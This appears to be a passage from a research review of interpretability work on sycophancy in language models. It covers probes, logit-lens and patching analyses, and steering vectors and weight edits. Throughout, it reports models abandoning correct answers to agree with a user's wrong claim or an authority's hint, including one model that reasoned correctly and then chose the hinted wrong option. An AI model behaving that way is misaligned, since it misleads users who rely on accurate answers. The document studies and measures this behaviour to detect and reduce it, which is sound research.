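Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this by training probes on Llama-2-7B with one term of the loss at a time. The confidence term alone gave 98% accuracy on statements about cities and 81% on film reviews, while the consistency term alone gave 70% and 60%. They found that the confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary most, because those directions give the most extreme probabilities. The method therefore succeeds more because truth is a prominent signal in these datasets than because of the logical consistency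 that motivated it.

### Alice's opinion of a film

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which property the methods find in practice, mainly in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The methods' accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance. The first principal component and many of the contrast-consistent probes identified the added word instead.

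In a more realistic version, the researchers introduced a character called Alice, an expert on film reviews, and added: "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." After each review came the line "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random, so her opinion carried no information about the review. The methods given no labels predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the review's sentiment, which they had classified well when she wasn't in the prompt. A plot of the activations along their three main directions of variation showed both signals, with Alice's opinion more prominent. The prompts split first by her opinion and then, within each half, by sentiment.

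The pattern was similar in other layers, for yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in T5-11B, a smaller model from Google. T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions, was less affected by Alice's opinion. Mentioning the opinion once had too little effect, so Farquhar and colleagues stated it five times, with lines such as "She says it's clearly positive." They suspect that the instruction training made the model more resistant. We would expect the opposite if all training after text prediction made opinions more prominent, but this result comes from one model, and instruction training is different from preference training.

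The Alice experiment is weaker evidence about users' beliefs than it looks:

- The target was the sentiment of a review. The model could read that from the page, whereas it has to recall the capital of Australia.
- The prompt stated the opinion outright, and Alice was a character and not the user.
- The last line of the prompt began "I think it is", after the claim that everyone copies Alice. A model predicting text should expect her answer next, so the methods may have found the expected answer instead of a belief.
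- Farquhar and colleagues add that the methods may only have detected whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice or the two words differed.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) repeated the experiment on six models with up to about 8 billion parameters and also found a smaller effect. In Mistral-7B, Alice's opinion reduced most contrast-consistent probes to chance accuracy on sentiment, but only a few probes predicted her opinion instead.

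### An opinion that Alice hasn't given yet

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an opinion that the model had to infer from worked examples. Alice reads a passage and chooses its topic from two options. In the examples, she answers correctly except when the topic is a company, an answer she avoids because she dislikes capitalism. The methods then have to classify a new passage for which her answer isn't given.

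Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while staying accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values, which suggests that the search could find her answer about as easily as the correct one. The first principal component still gave the correct topic. Of these tests, this one comes closest to testing an inferred belief, though the prompt includes an explanation of Alice's rule and a statement that she will apply it again. The inference is much shorter than in the case of the traveller who booked a hotel by the Sydney Opera House.

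Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result. None of their probes on Mistral-7B tracked Alice's opinion, and the first principal component classified every company correctly. They think this is most likely because Mistral-7B is much smaller than Chinchilla. Yet Alice's rule lowered Mistral's accuracy on companies from 96% to 39%. The prompt asked what Alice would say, so these "errors" were reasonable answers. An opinion can therefore determine a model's output without being the most prominent signal in the activations researchers examine.

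### A professor's answer, odd punctuation and politics

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests with a wider range of methods and a newer model, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained a school-level word problem from the maths dataset GSM8K, with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the methods had to pick the correct one. The researchers then added a feature unrelated to correctness to one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

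| Feature added to one solution | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor had given the same answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Unusual punctuation, such as extra exclamation marks | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Stayed within 2 points |

So an opinion was more distracting than a change of style. The researchers call the first feature sycophancy, but the added line gives a professor's opinion, not the user's. It reads "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by a number. A professor's answer is normally good evidence about a maths problem, so a user's own guess might stand out less.

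Canavan and colleagues ran two further tests using features already present in the data. When the task was to separate factually correct political statements from incorrect ones, nearly all the methods separated left-wing statements from right-wing ones instead. When the task was to identify sexually explicit online comments, nearly all the methods tracked toxicity at least as well as explicitness. The political result is hard to interpret, because an 8-billion-parameter model can often identify a statement's politics from its wording but may lack the facts needed to judge its accuracy. The maths test is easier to interpret, because the same methods did better on the same problems without the added feature.

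One of the methods that failed on the political statements was a probe trained on labeled true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. Despite those labels, it followed political leaning more closely than correctness. Labels from one subject therefore don't guarantee that a probe will track truth in another subject where a different feature is prominent.

The researchers tried several remedies, and none worked reliably:

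- **Combining many principal components.** This method adds up the scores from the first 128 or 256 components, weighting each by its agreement with the others or by its accuracy on the number comparisons. It can use truth even when truth isn't the first component. It was the only method to favour correctness over politics on the political statements, but it didn't solve the problem with the online comments.
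- **Repeated self-labelling.** The model labels some examples, and its labels become worked examples for the next round. This helped with the online comments but not with the political statements. In a separate test that mixed maths answers with political opinions, it ended up marking all the liberal opinions as correct, according to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work.
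- **Normalising in groups.** Laurito and colleagues' method, described below, gave no appreciable gain when the prompt included the professor's answer.

### Why a labelled probe can still read the truth

In the example with $|v_T| = 1$ and $|v_U| = 1.5$, the first principal component follows the user's view and is right about truth only half the time. If $v_U$ shrank from slightly longer than $v_T$ to slightly shorter, the component would switch to following truth. The switch is less abrupt in real activations, which are noisier. A labelled difference-of-averages probe fitted on crossed labels is right every time, however long $v_U$ is, because the user's view averages out.

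Laurito and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B show the same gap on examples that weren't used to train the probes. The last two rows use general claims, many designed to exploit common misconceptions.

| Prompts | Contrast-consistent search | First principal component | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with a random word added | 53% | 51% | 94% |
| Film reviews with Alice's opinion added | 56% | 68% | 85% |
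| General claims, plain prompt | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| General claims, with an instruction to read literally and avoid myths | 73% | 79% | 81% |

The instruction in the last row made truth more prominent without making it any easier for a labelled probe to read.

Laurito and colleagues' remedy also relies on this difference. It averages the two activations in each pair, sorts the pairs into groups with similar averages, and normalises each group separately. If the opinion is the same for every pair in a group, each "Yes" activation contains the same $u\,v_U$, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Truth still varies within the group, so its signal remains. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, this raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 56% to 77%, but that of the first principal component only from 68% to 69%.

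Truth can become a less prominent signal even when nobody adds a distraction. Schouten and Bloem used true and false statements about cities, each ending in a country name and a full stop. At the country name, the first principal component separated true from false with 99% accuracy. At the full stop, the first component was at chance (51%) and the second reached 97%. In a set of questions about causes and effects, the most prominent direction corresponded to whether the suggested answer was pleasant or unpleasant, and the next one identified the correct answer 70% of the time.

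These experiments show that a stated opinion can be more prominent than the correct answer, but not that it is more extractable. Showing that would require comparing how many labels a probe needs for each, which none of these studies did. The difference between prominence and extractability is clearest when the labels are crossed. In ordinary conversations, where users are mostly right, prominence can bias a labelled probe too, because a long $v_U$ then tilts the probe towards the user's view.

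## What happens inside a model when the user is wrong

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, correctly answers "(D) Helium" to a multiple-choice science question when the user gives no opinion. If the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, the model answers "(B)". Several research groups have studied this model under this kind of pressure, so we can combine their results to trace both answers from layer to layer.

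*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) put a wrong opinion before exam questions and found that seven small models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes errors the models would have made anyway. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying et al., 2026) counted only questions that Llama-3.1-8B reliably got right. On 32.8% of these, at least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed the model's answer.

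Repeating a wrong answer doesn't always change the model's answer. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, proved for an idealised model that repeating the same assertion moves the prediction towards a fixed limit, which depends on the question. Some answers therefore flip almost at once, and others never do.

### Where each answer becomes visible

At its last layer, a model converts an activation into a score, or logit, for every possible next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. Wang and colleagues used it to give each option $x$ a decision score:

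$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}},$$

where $l_x$ is the option's logit and $l_{\min}$ and $l_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of the four. If options A to D have logits of 2, 5, 3 and 4, B scores 1 and D scores 0.67.

In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stands out in layers 1 to 10. At around layers 16 to 19, the right answer pulls ahead if the prompt contains no opinion, but if it does contain one, the user's answer pulls ahead instead and is dominant by about layer 19.

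The right answer never builds up a lead in the lens readings, so despite the paper's title, they don't show the model first favoring the right answer and then switching. Pandey found something similar in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026). The gap between replies that resisted the user and replies that agreed kept growing until the last layer, with no separate point at which a correct answer was replaced.

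The logit lens can miss information that isn't yet in the format of the output, so the early layers may contain information about both answers even though the logit lens shows neither. For this reason, *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses a "tuned lens", which learns a separate translation for each layer.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the opinion changes the model's whole prediction at each layer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions without the opinion ($P$) and with it ($Q$):

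$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

The divergence stays close to zero until the late layers and rises after the decision scores have shifted. Wang and colleagues infer that the opinion first changes the preferred answer and then changes the representation more deeply. But they computed both the divergence and the decision scores through the logit lens, so the later rise could just mean the model is becoming more confident in its output. They also changed answers in both directions by swapping activations between the two prompts, but in Llama they made the swap at the last layer, where little computation remains.

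### The user's answer arrives first

Chen, Ying and colleagues looked for the opinion before it becomes visible in the output. They ran the model on a question with the user's opinion, and replaced the activation at the last word of the prompt with the one from the same question without the opinion. They did this at one layer at a time and measured how far the original answer recovered:

$$\bar\Delta(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}.$$

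Here $\Delta$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new answer. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

As a control, they swapped the labels on two options so that helium became (B). The model then outputs "(B)" because that is the correct answer. On these relabelled prompts, replacing the activation had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from layer 17 on, so the model picks its answer at about that layer. On the prompts with an opinion, the effect began at around layer 12. The last word therefore holds something that favours hydrogen about five layers before the model picks an answer.

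A small set of attention heads carries information about which answer the user prefers. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same whether the user gave the answer's letter or described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element", so the heads aren't just copying a word from the prompt. They seem to carry a reference to the user's preferred option, much like the "second drink" label that Prakash and colleagues found. Moving these heads' output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as moving the output of the later heads that pick the answer.

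If the user only asks "Are you sure?", without stating a preferred option, Llama relies on mostly different early heads. Probes on several of them could read the model's original, correct answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues think these heads suppress that answer. If so, the correct answer can be easy to read just as the model abandons it.

### Both answers in the same activations

The same study comes closest to directly comparing truth with the user's belief. Chen, Ying and colleagues trained probes to read the right answer and the user's wrong answer from the output of the same heads.

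| Heads in Llama-3.1-8B | Without the user's opinion | With the user's wrong opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Early heads that carry the opinion | Neither answer strongly readable | User's answer strongly readable, right answer not |
| Later heads that pick the answer | Right answer strongly readable | User's answer strongly readable |

The user's answer is clearly more decodable than the true answer in these heads, but the comparison favours it. The researchers chose the early heads because they affect sycophancy, so truth could be more decodable elsewhere. They also kept only the ten directions along which each head's output varies most, which can discard a truth signal that varies less.

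The labels also don't vary independently. In every example where the user gives an opinion, the user is wrong and the model agrees, so the user's answer is also the model's reply. In the later heads, a probe for either one therefore also detects the other. Since the user is never right, a probe that detects only the user's letter can be used to rule out that option, which raises chance accuracy on the correct answer from a quarter to a third.

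No published study appears to have decoded both truth and the user's view from the same activations while varying the two independently. Lu's design is similar, but it varies truth and the model's judgement of its own answer, and it doesn't include a user's view.

### Does the model lose the right answer?

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) argues that a wrong hint erases the right answer. The researchers trained probes to read the correct option from activations on medical exam questions, then tested them on the same questions with an added hint that a board-certified physician favoured a wrong option. The probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in the late layers on questions where the hint changed Gemma-2-9B's answer, but stayed nearly perfect where the model resisted the hint.

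But 5% is far below the 25% that guessing would give, which suggests the same failure as in Jayabahu's game, where a truth probe followed the expected answer. When there is no hint and the model can answer the question, the correct option is also the one it chooses, so these probes may have learned to detect the model's upcoming reply. Joswin and colleagues' nonlinear probe also failed, but it was trained on the same labels.

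Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, used the same kind of probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 400 humanities questions the model could answer confidently. They varied where the wrong answer came from:

| Source of the wrong answer | Model still right | Probe right |
|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments, with no names and no claim of consensus | 90% | 89% |
| The user, in one forceful message | 56% | 36% |
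| Three named AI models with persuasive arguments, in the user's message | 24% | 19% |
| The same arguments, placed in the model's own earlier turns | 2% | 2% |

In 8 of their 12 conditions, the two percentages are within three points of each other, as we would expect if the probe mostly detects the model's upcoming reply. The largest gap is for the forceful user, where the probe was right 20 points less often than the model. The user's answer may be prominent in the activations even on some questions where the model doesn't adopt it, but Joswin and colleagues saw no such effect on questions where their models resisted the user's answer.

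Models retain some correct knowledge when the user is wrong. In one of Joswin and colleagues' examples, Gemma-2-9B reasoned correctly that a diabetic patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, then chose the hinted option, which listed bicarbonate as high.

Probes for correctness can have the same problem when the user never names an answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained such a probe on first replies from Qwen2.5-7B and applied it unchanged to later turns. The probe's score rose when the model switched to a correct answer, but it also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again. Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether the model keeps its answer. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support for this, but the pattern didn't hold on new questions in four other models.

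### Who the opinion comes from

Wang and colleagues compared "I believe" with "they believe". All seven models agreed more often with the first-person version, by 13.6% on average. In Llama, both versions changed the prediction very little until about layer 24, after which the first-person version changed it faster and further. The two versions also pushed the activations in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine of −0.04 for users described as advanced.

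Users' claimed expertise (beginner, intermediate or expert) changed the agreement rate by at most 4.4% in any model. At Llama's last layer, the average activations for the three levels nearly coincided, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.997. Wang and colleagues conclude that models don't encode the user's authority. But their comparison used only the few directions along which the activations vary most, so it shows only that authority isn't prominent in those directions. A probe trained on labelled examples may well be able to detect claimed expertise when the prompt contains "I am a professor".

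In Joswin and colleagues' experiment, the authority of the person giving a hint had a large effect on accuracy. Without hints, the three models got about 60% of the medical questions right. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint lowered accuracy less when it came from a chief resident, and less still when it came from a medical student. At the layer where the hinted answer took over in Gemma, the physician's hint also moved the activations about 40% further than the other hints did.

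Joswin and colleagues suggest three reasons for the disagreement. They gave their experts recognised professional ranks, whereas Wang and colleagues described the experts' competence. Their experts spoke about their own field, but Wang and colleagues paired fields and questions at random, so a machine-learning specialist might give an opinion on biology. Their hints also reported a third person's view, whereas anyone can claim to be an expert in the first person. So a model can represent authority and respond to it, but the physician in Joswin and colleagues' prompts is not the user.

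### What truth probes make of a sycophantic answer

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked whether a probe that detects ordinary falsehoods also detects sycophantic ones. They trained probes on five kinds of truth:

- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
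- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** whether an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, is wrong.

In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others.

To build the sycophantic set, the researchers asked science and maths questions neutrally and recorded the model's answers. They then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who names an answer. The set contains pairs like this one:

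| Label | Model's neutral answer | User's answer | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | A | A |
| Sycophantic lie | A | D | D |

Because the reply agrees with the user in both rows, a probe can succeed only by detecting whether the model changed its answer. Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer on only 8.5% of questions, and did so less often when it was confident or when its first answer was right.

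Truth probes scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on this set, but a probe trained on the set itself scored above 0.95. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on every kind of truth and on the sycophantic lies.

One reading of the 0.55 is that the user's opinion destroys the truth signal. Another is that the signal survives, but the sycophantic set asks for a different distinction, between changed and kept answers. The joint probe counts against a total loss, because something in the activations separates the two cases. But it doesn't show that the model marks its sycophantic answers as false. Suppose true and false statements differ along a direction $v_T$, and kept and changed answers differ along a perpendicular direction $v_C$. A truth probe with $\theta = v_T$ is then at chance on changed answers, since $v_T^{\top}v_C = 0$. A joint probe can simply add the two directions:

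$$\theta = v_T + v_C, \qquad \theta^{\top}v_T = |v_T|^2, \qquad \theta^{\top}v_C = |v_C|^2.$$

The joint probe separates both sets perfectly, although they share no signal. This result supports the second reading, in which the probe encounters a different distinction, but leaves open whether a separate truth signal also remains.

Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted set supports the same conclusion. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and labeled true statements as lies because those statements violate what the user expects. Truth probes did poorly on this set too, and a probe trained on it scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance. A joint probe that handles both sets must classify true statements as honest in the ordinary set and as lies in the inverted one, so it can't be detecting factual truth.

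The user may also sometimes persuade the model. The biographies describe people with doctorates, and the model deferred to the user more often when it was unsure. If it came to believe the user's answer, a truth probe that didn't flag that answer as false would be working correctly. However, the probes did equally badly when Ying and colleagues kept only questions the model had first answered correctly.

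### How the directions relate

Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the new set. They used a cosine that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}},$$

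where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of those activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, but most of the variation lies along fewer than 100 directions, and the rest add noise to the ordinary cosine. Definitional and empirical truth had an ordinary cosine near zero even though a probe for one scored 0.99 on the other. The near-zero cosines that Sturgeon and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues reported are therefore weak evidence that two signals are unrelated.

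The researchers then tested whether the directions affect answers, using Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions. They steered along each direction and measured the change in

$$\log P(\text{right answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer of the same type}).$$

Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the right answer by about 5%. The general direction, which worked across all the sets, lowered it by 0.07, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it by more. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, as in the example above, and that only the specific ones influence the output. The effects are small, and the questions were all factual, which favours the factual directions.

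### Before and after post-training

Truth probes did better on sycophantic answers in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in post-trained models, which have also had instruction tuning and preference training. Probes trained on every kind of truth except ethical scored 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions. (The 0.62 differs from the earlier 0.55 partly because Ying and colleagues used different training sets and probe settings.) Two Qwen models showed the same decline, but only with one of the probe settings.

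Chen, Ying and colleagues found a related change in Llama-3.1-8B. Seven of the ten most influential opinion-carrying heads were the same in the base and post-trained models, but the top ten had more than twice as much effect after post-training. The heads that pick the answer hardly changed.

Base models also give in to wrong opinions. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and post-trained versions of four model families under three kinds of pressure. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the base model gave up its correct answer at least as often as the post-trained version. Post-training may therefore strengthen the internal signal for what the user believes and separate it from the signal for what is true, without creating the tendency to follow the user.

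### Sentence by sentence in reasoning models

In reasoning models, the two answers can compete over time as well as over layers. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four such models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami suggests a wrong answer about what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, Duszenko measured how far it leaned towards the right answer:

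$$\log\frac{P(\text{right answer})}{P(\text{user's answer})}.$$

For the first four sentences, the model correctly favoured earthquakes and volcanoes. In the fifth, it mentioned the destroyed village and said it was leaning towards tidal waves, and the score fell from +5.4 to −2.4.

Duszenko trained small nonlinear networks to predict this score from the activation at the end of each sentence. The networks explained 48% to 74% of its variation, depending on the model, while linear versions explained 14% to 46%. But the score is a ratio, so it falls if the right answer becomes less likely or the user's answer becomes more likely. Predicting it well therefore doesn't show whether the activations contain information about the right answer or the user's answer.

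In a second test, linear probes had to pick out sentences that commit the model to an answer. To label the sentences, Duszenko had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted if it changed the share of correct final answers by at least a set amount. With a threshold of 20 percentage points, the probes compared with a text classifier as follows:

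| Model | Activation probe | Word statistics only | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | +15.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | +2.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 |

Only the Llama model's activations gave a large advantage over the text. In Falcon, the text did better, perhaps because it keeps some information in a separate memory that the probes didn't read. The text scores measure how well a classifier can pick out sentences, so they don't show how much of the lean towards the user it could predict from the wording alone.

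Probes applied at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, predicted an upcoming sycophantic sentence with only 55% to 68% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 73% to 78% by the end of that sentence. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning. But all of these conversations contain a wrong suggestion from the user, so the low early scores mean that the probes couldn't yet predict whether the model would follow it. The suggestion itself may have been decodable from the start.

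## Whether these signals drive what the model says

A probe can read a signal that the model never uses. Steering tests whether changing the signal also changes the answer.

### How to make and test a steering vector

A steering vector $v$ is usually a difference of averages, like the simplest probe. The two averages come from sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as replies that give in to a mistaken user and replies that don't. While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to each activation $h$ at the same layer:

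$$v = \mu^{\text{with}} - \mu^{\text{without}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive strength $\alpha$ should produce more of the behaviour and a negative one less. The researcher can also remove the direction from the activation. If $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length 1, this gives

$$h' = h - (\hat v^{\top} h)\,\hat v.$$

Adding the vector tests whether the signal is enough to cause the behaviour. Removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

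The vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. For example, if the sycophantic answer is "(A)" more often than "(B)", the vector partly encodes the letter A. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) guards against this by extracting a second sycophancy direction from 300 items with balanced answer letters.

Pushing the model's activations in any direction may disturb it enough to change some answers, so a change in the output alone isn't evidence that the direction means what its label suggests. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of a random direction. They also vary the strength $\alpha$, because a real effect should grow with it. Finally, they check that the text stays coherent, because nonsense can't count as agreement with anyone.

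In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) applied all of these controls to Llama-3-8B. The prompt told the model to chat as a friend and asked whether it agreed with the user's opinion. Buchan presented both sides of each topic, such as whether cats or dogs are better. On seven topics, including this one, the model usually agreed with either side, with an average agreement of 93%.

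Buchan's vector was the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed. It cut agreement on the sycophantic topics to 33% at strength 1 and to 9% at strength 2. At least 88% of replies were valid at strength 2, but fewer than 68% were at strength 4. The vector reduced sycophantic agreement by 75 percentage points more than it reduced agreement with well-known facts. For a random direction, that difference was 7 points.

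The vector passed the usual controls, but it also made the model 20% less likely to agree with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round. A test with only false claims would not have shown this side effect, because the model already rejected claims such as that the Earth is flat. With a neutral prompt, where the model was already hardly sycophantic, the vector at strength 1 reduced agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%. Buchan concludes that the vector encodes disagreement in general.

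### Which parts of the model respond to steering

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared steering at different places in two small models. After the model answered a question, the user replied with a line such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The researchers measured how often the model then abandoned a correct answer.

They trained probes to detect this behaviour in attention heads, in whole layers and in feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each position separately. In Gemma-3-4B, probe accuracy reached 99.6% on whole layers and 97.3% on feed-forward blocks. It was high even in early layers, which suggests that wording helped, since replies that give in often contain an apology. The researchers then steered along the probes' directions:

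| Intervention | Correct answers abandoned, Gemma-3-4B | Correct answers abandoned, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in feed-forward blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in whole layers | 41.2% | 44.2% |

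Only steering the attention heads gave a clear improvement. In Llama, steering along a random direction lowered the rate by 9 points, so the probe direction accounts for about 18 of the 27 points by which the rate fell. On two other sets of questions, steering the heads lowered the rate by 1 to 8 points. Steering four feed-forward layers of Llama at once cut the accuracy of its first answers from 52% to 42%, and steering several layers sometimes produced text such as "Einstein, but Einstein...".

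In Gemma, the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the end of the conversation, where the user expresses doubt and the model starts to apologise. The 32 heads with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly. Steering may work by reducing the weight the model gives to the user's objection, although the researchers treat the attention patterns only as a correlation. The user doesn't name an alternative answer in these conversations, so these heads can't be encoding one.

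Other heads seem to help keep the model from agreeing with users' false claims. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* ranked heads by how much their output changes when a user's claim is false, and again by how much it changes when an isolated statement is false. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both rankings. Silencing these shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%. The model could still tell true from false, with accuracy on isolated statements going from 69% to 70%, but it stopped acting on the difference when a user was wrong.

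The result was similar in Qwen2.5-32B, but accuracy in Qwen3-8B was 50% before and after, the same as guessing on true-or-false questions. In models with 70 billion parameters, silencing the shared heads no longer had a clear effect, perhaps because other heads can compensate.

### Editing a single weight matrix

Steering changes activations for as long as the researcher keeps intervening. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, instead made a permanent edit to one weight matrix in one feed-forward block. Any such matrix $W$ is a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

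$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each part measures how far the incoming activation lies along $v_i$ and writes that amount, multiplied by $\sigma_i$, along $u_i$. Noël shrank the dominant part, the one with the largest $\sigma_i$. In ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, this cut sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and the reduction grew steadily with the size of the edit. Enlarging the dominant part raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral prompts.

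The edit failed on Mistral-7B-v0.3. Noël had predicted this from the model's weights, in which compliance seemed spread over many parts of the matrix. Buchan's vector also worked poorly on a Mistral-7B model, lowering sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%.

These reductions are large, but they are weak evidence of which signal the edit weakened. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël chooses the layer from the weights alone, without comparing sycophantic and honest examples. The dominant part of a matrix may affect much else, and strong edits did damage other abilities. A small enough edit avoided this in at least one model, Gemma-4-E2B, which became less sycophantic and better at reasoning. Noël measured sycophancy by making the model choose between fixed options. The measured sycophancy rate would also fall if the edit made the model less willing to agree with anyone,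 so it would be useful to add Buchan's test with correct claims.

### One kind of sycophancy or several

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* built separate vectors for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement vectors were almost identical in layers 2 to 10 (a cosine of 0.99) and almost perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). The praise vector was close to perpendicular to both throughout. Steering with the vector for agreeing with false claims changed that behaviour by 17 points on average over all layers, and changed the other behaviours by at most 1 point.

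The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is good, but the evidence for two separate kinds of agreement is weaker. The researchers kept only facts the model could answer correctly, so before steering it agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. They then steered sycophantic agreement (with false claims) up and genuine agreement (with true claims) down. A single "agree" vector could have produced the same results. Adding it would mostly raise agreement with false claims, because agreement with true ones was already near its maximum, and subtracting it would mostly lower agreement with true claims, because agreement with false ones was already near zero.

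The geometry also has a simpler explanation. Suppose the activation is $x = a\,v_A + c\,v_C$, where $a$ is $+1$ if the reply agrees with the user and $-1$ if not, and $c$ is $+1$ if the user's claim is true and $-1$ if not. If all four combinations are equally common, comparing each kind of agreement with the other three cases gives

$$w_{\text{sycophantic}} = \tfrac{4}{3}(v_A - v_C), \qquad w_{\text{genuine}} = \tfrac{4}{3}(v_A + v_C).$$

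If $v_A$ and $v_C$ are perpendicular, the cosine between these two vectors is

$$\frac{|v_A|^2 - |v_C|^2}{|v_A|^2 + |v_C|^2}.$$

This value is close to 1 in layers where the model has barely begun to represent whether the claim is true, and 0 where the signals for agreeing and for truth are equally strong. These two signals would therefore be enough to produce the observed pattern.

Harder tests give better evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separable. On TruthfulQA questions where the user suggests an answer, the unsteered model agreed with misinformation in about half of its outputs, so steering could raise or lower the rate. The sycophantic-agreement vector changed its target behaviour 4.5 times as much as the next most affected behaviour, and the genuine-agreement vector changed its target 2.9 times as much. In multi-turn conversations built on an unstated false assumption,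 the sycophantic vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine vector.

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) distinguished factual sycophancy, where the model corrects a false claim but accepts it after the user pushes back, from opinion sycophancy, where the model declines to take sides but then adopts the user's opinion. They built a vector for each and tested both vectors on both behaviours.

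| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual probe's AUROC on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe's AUROC on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
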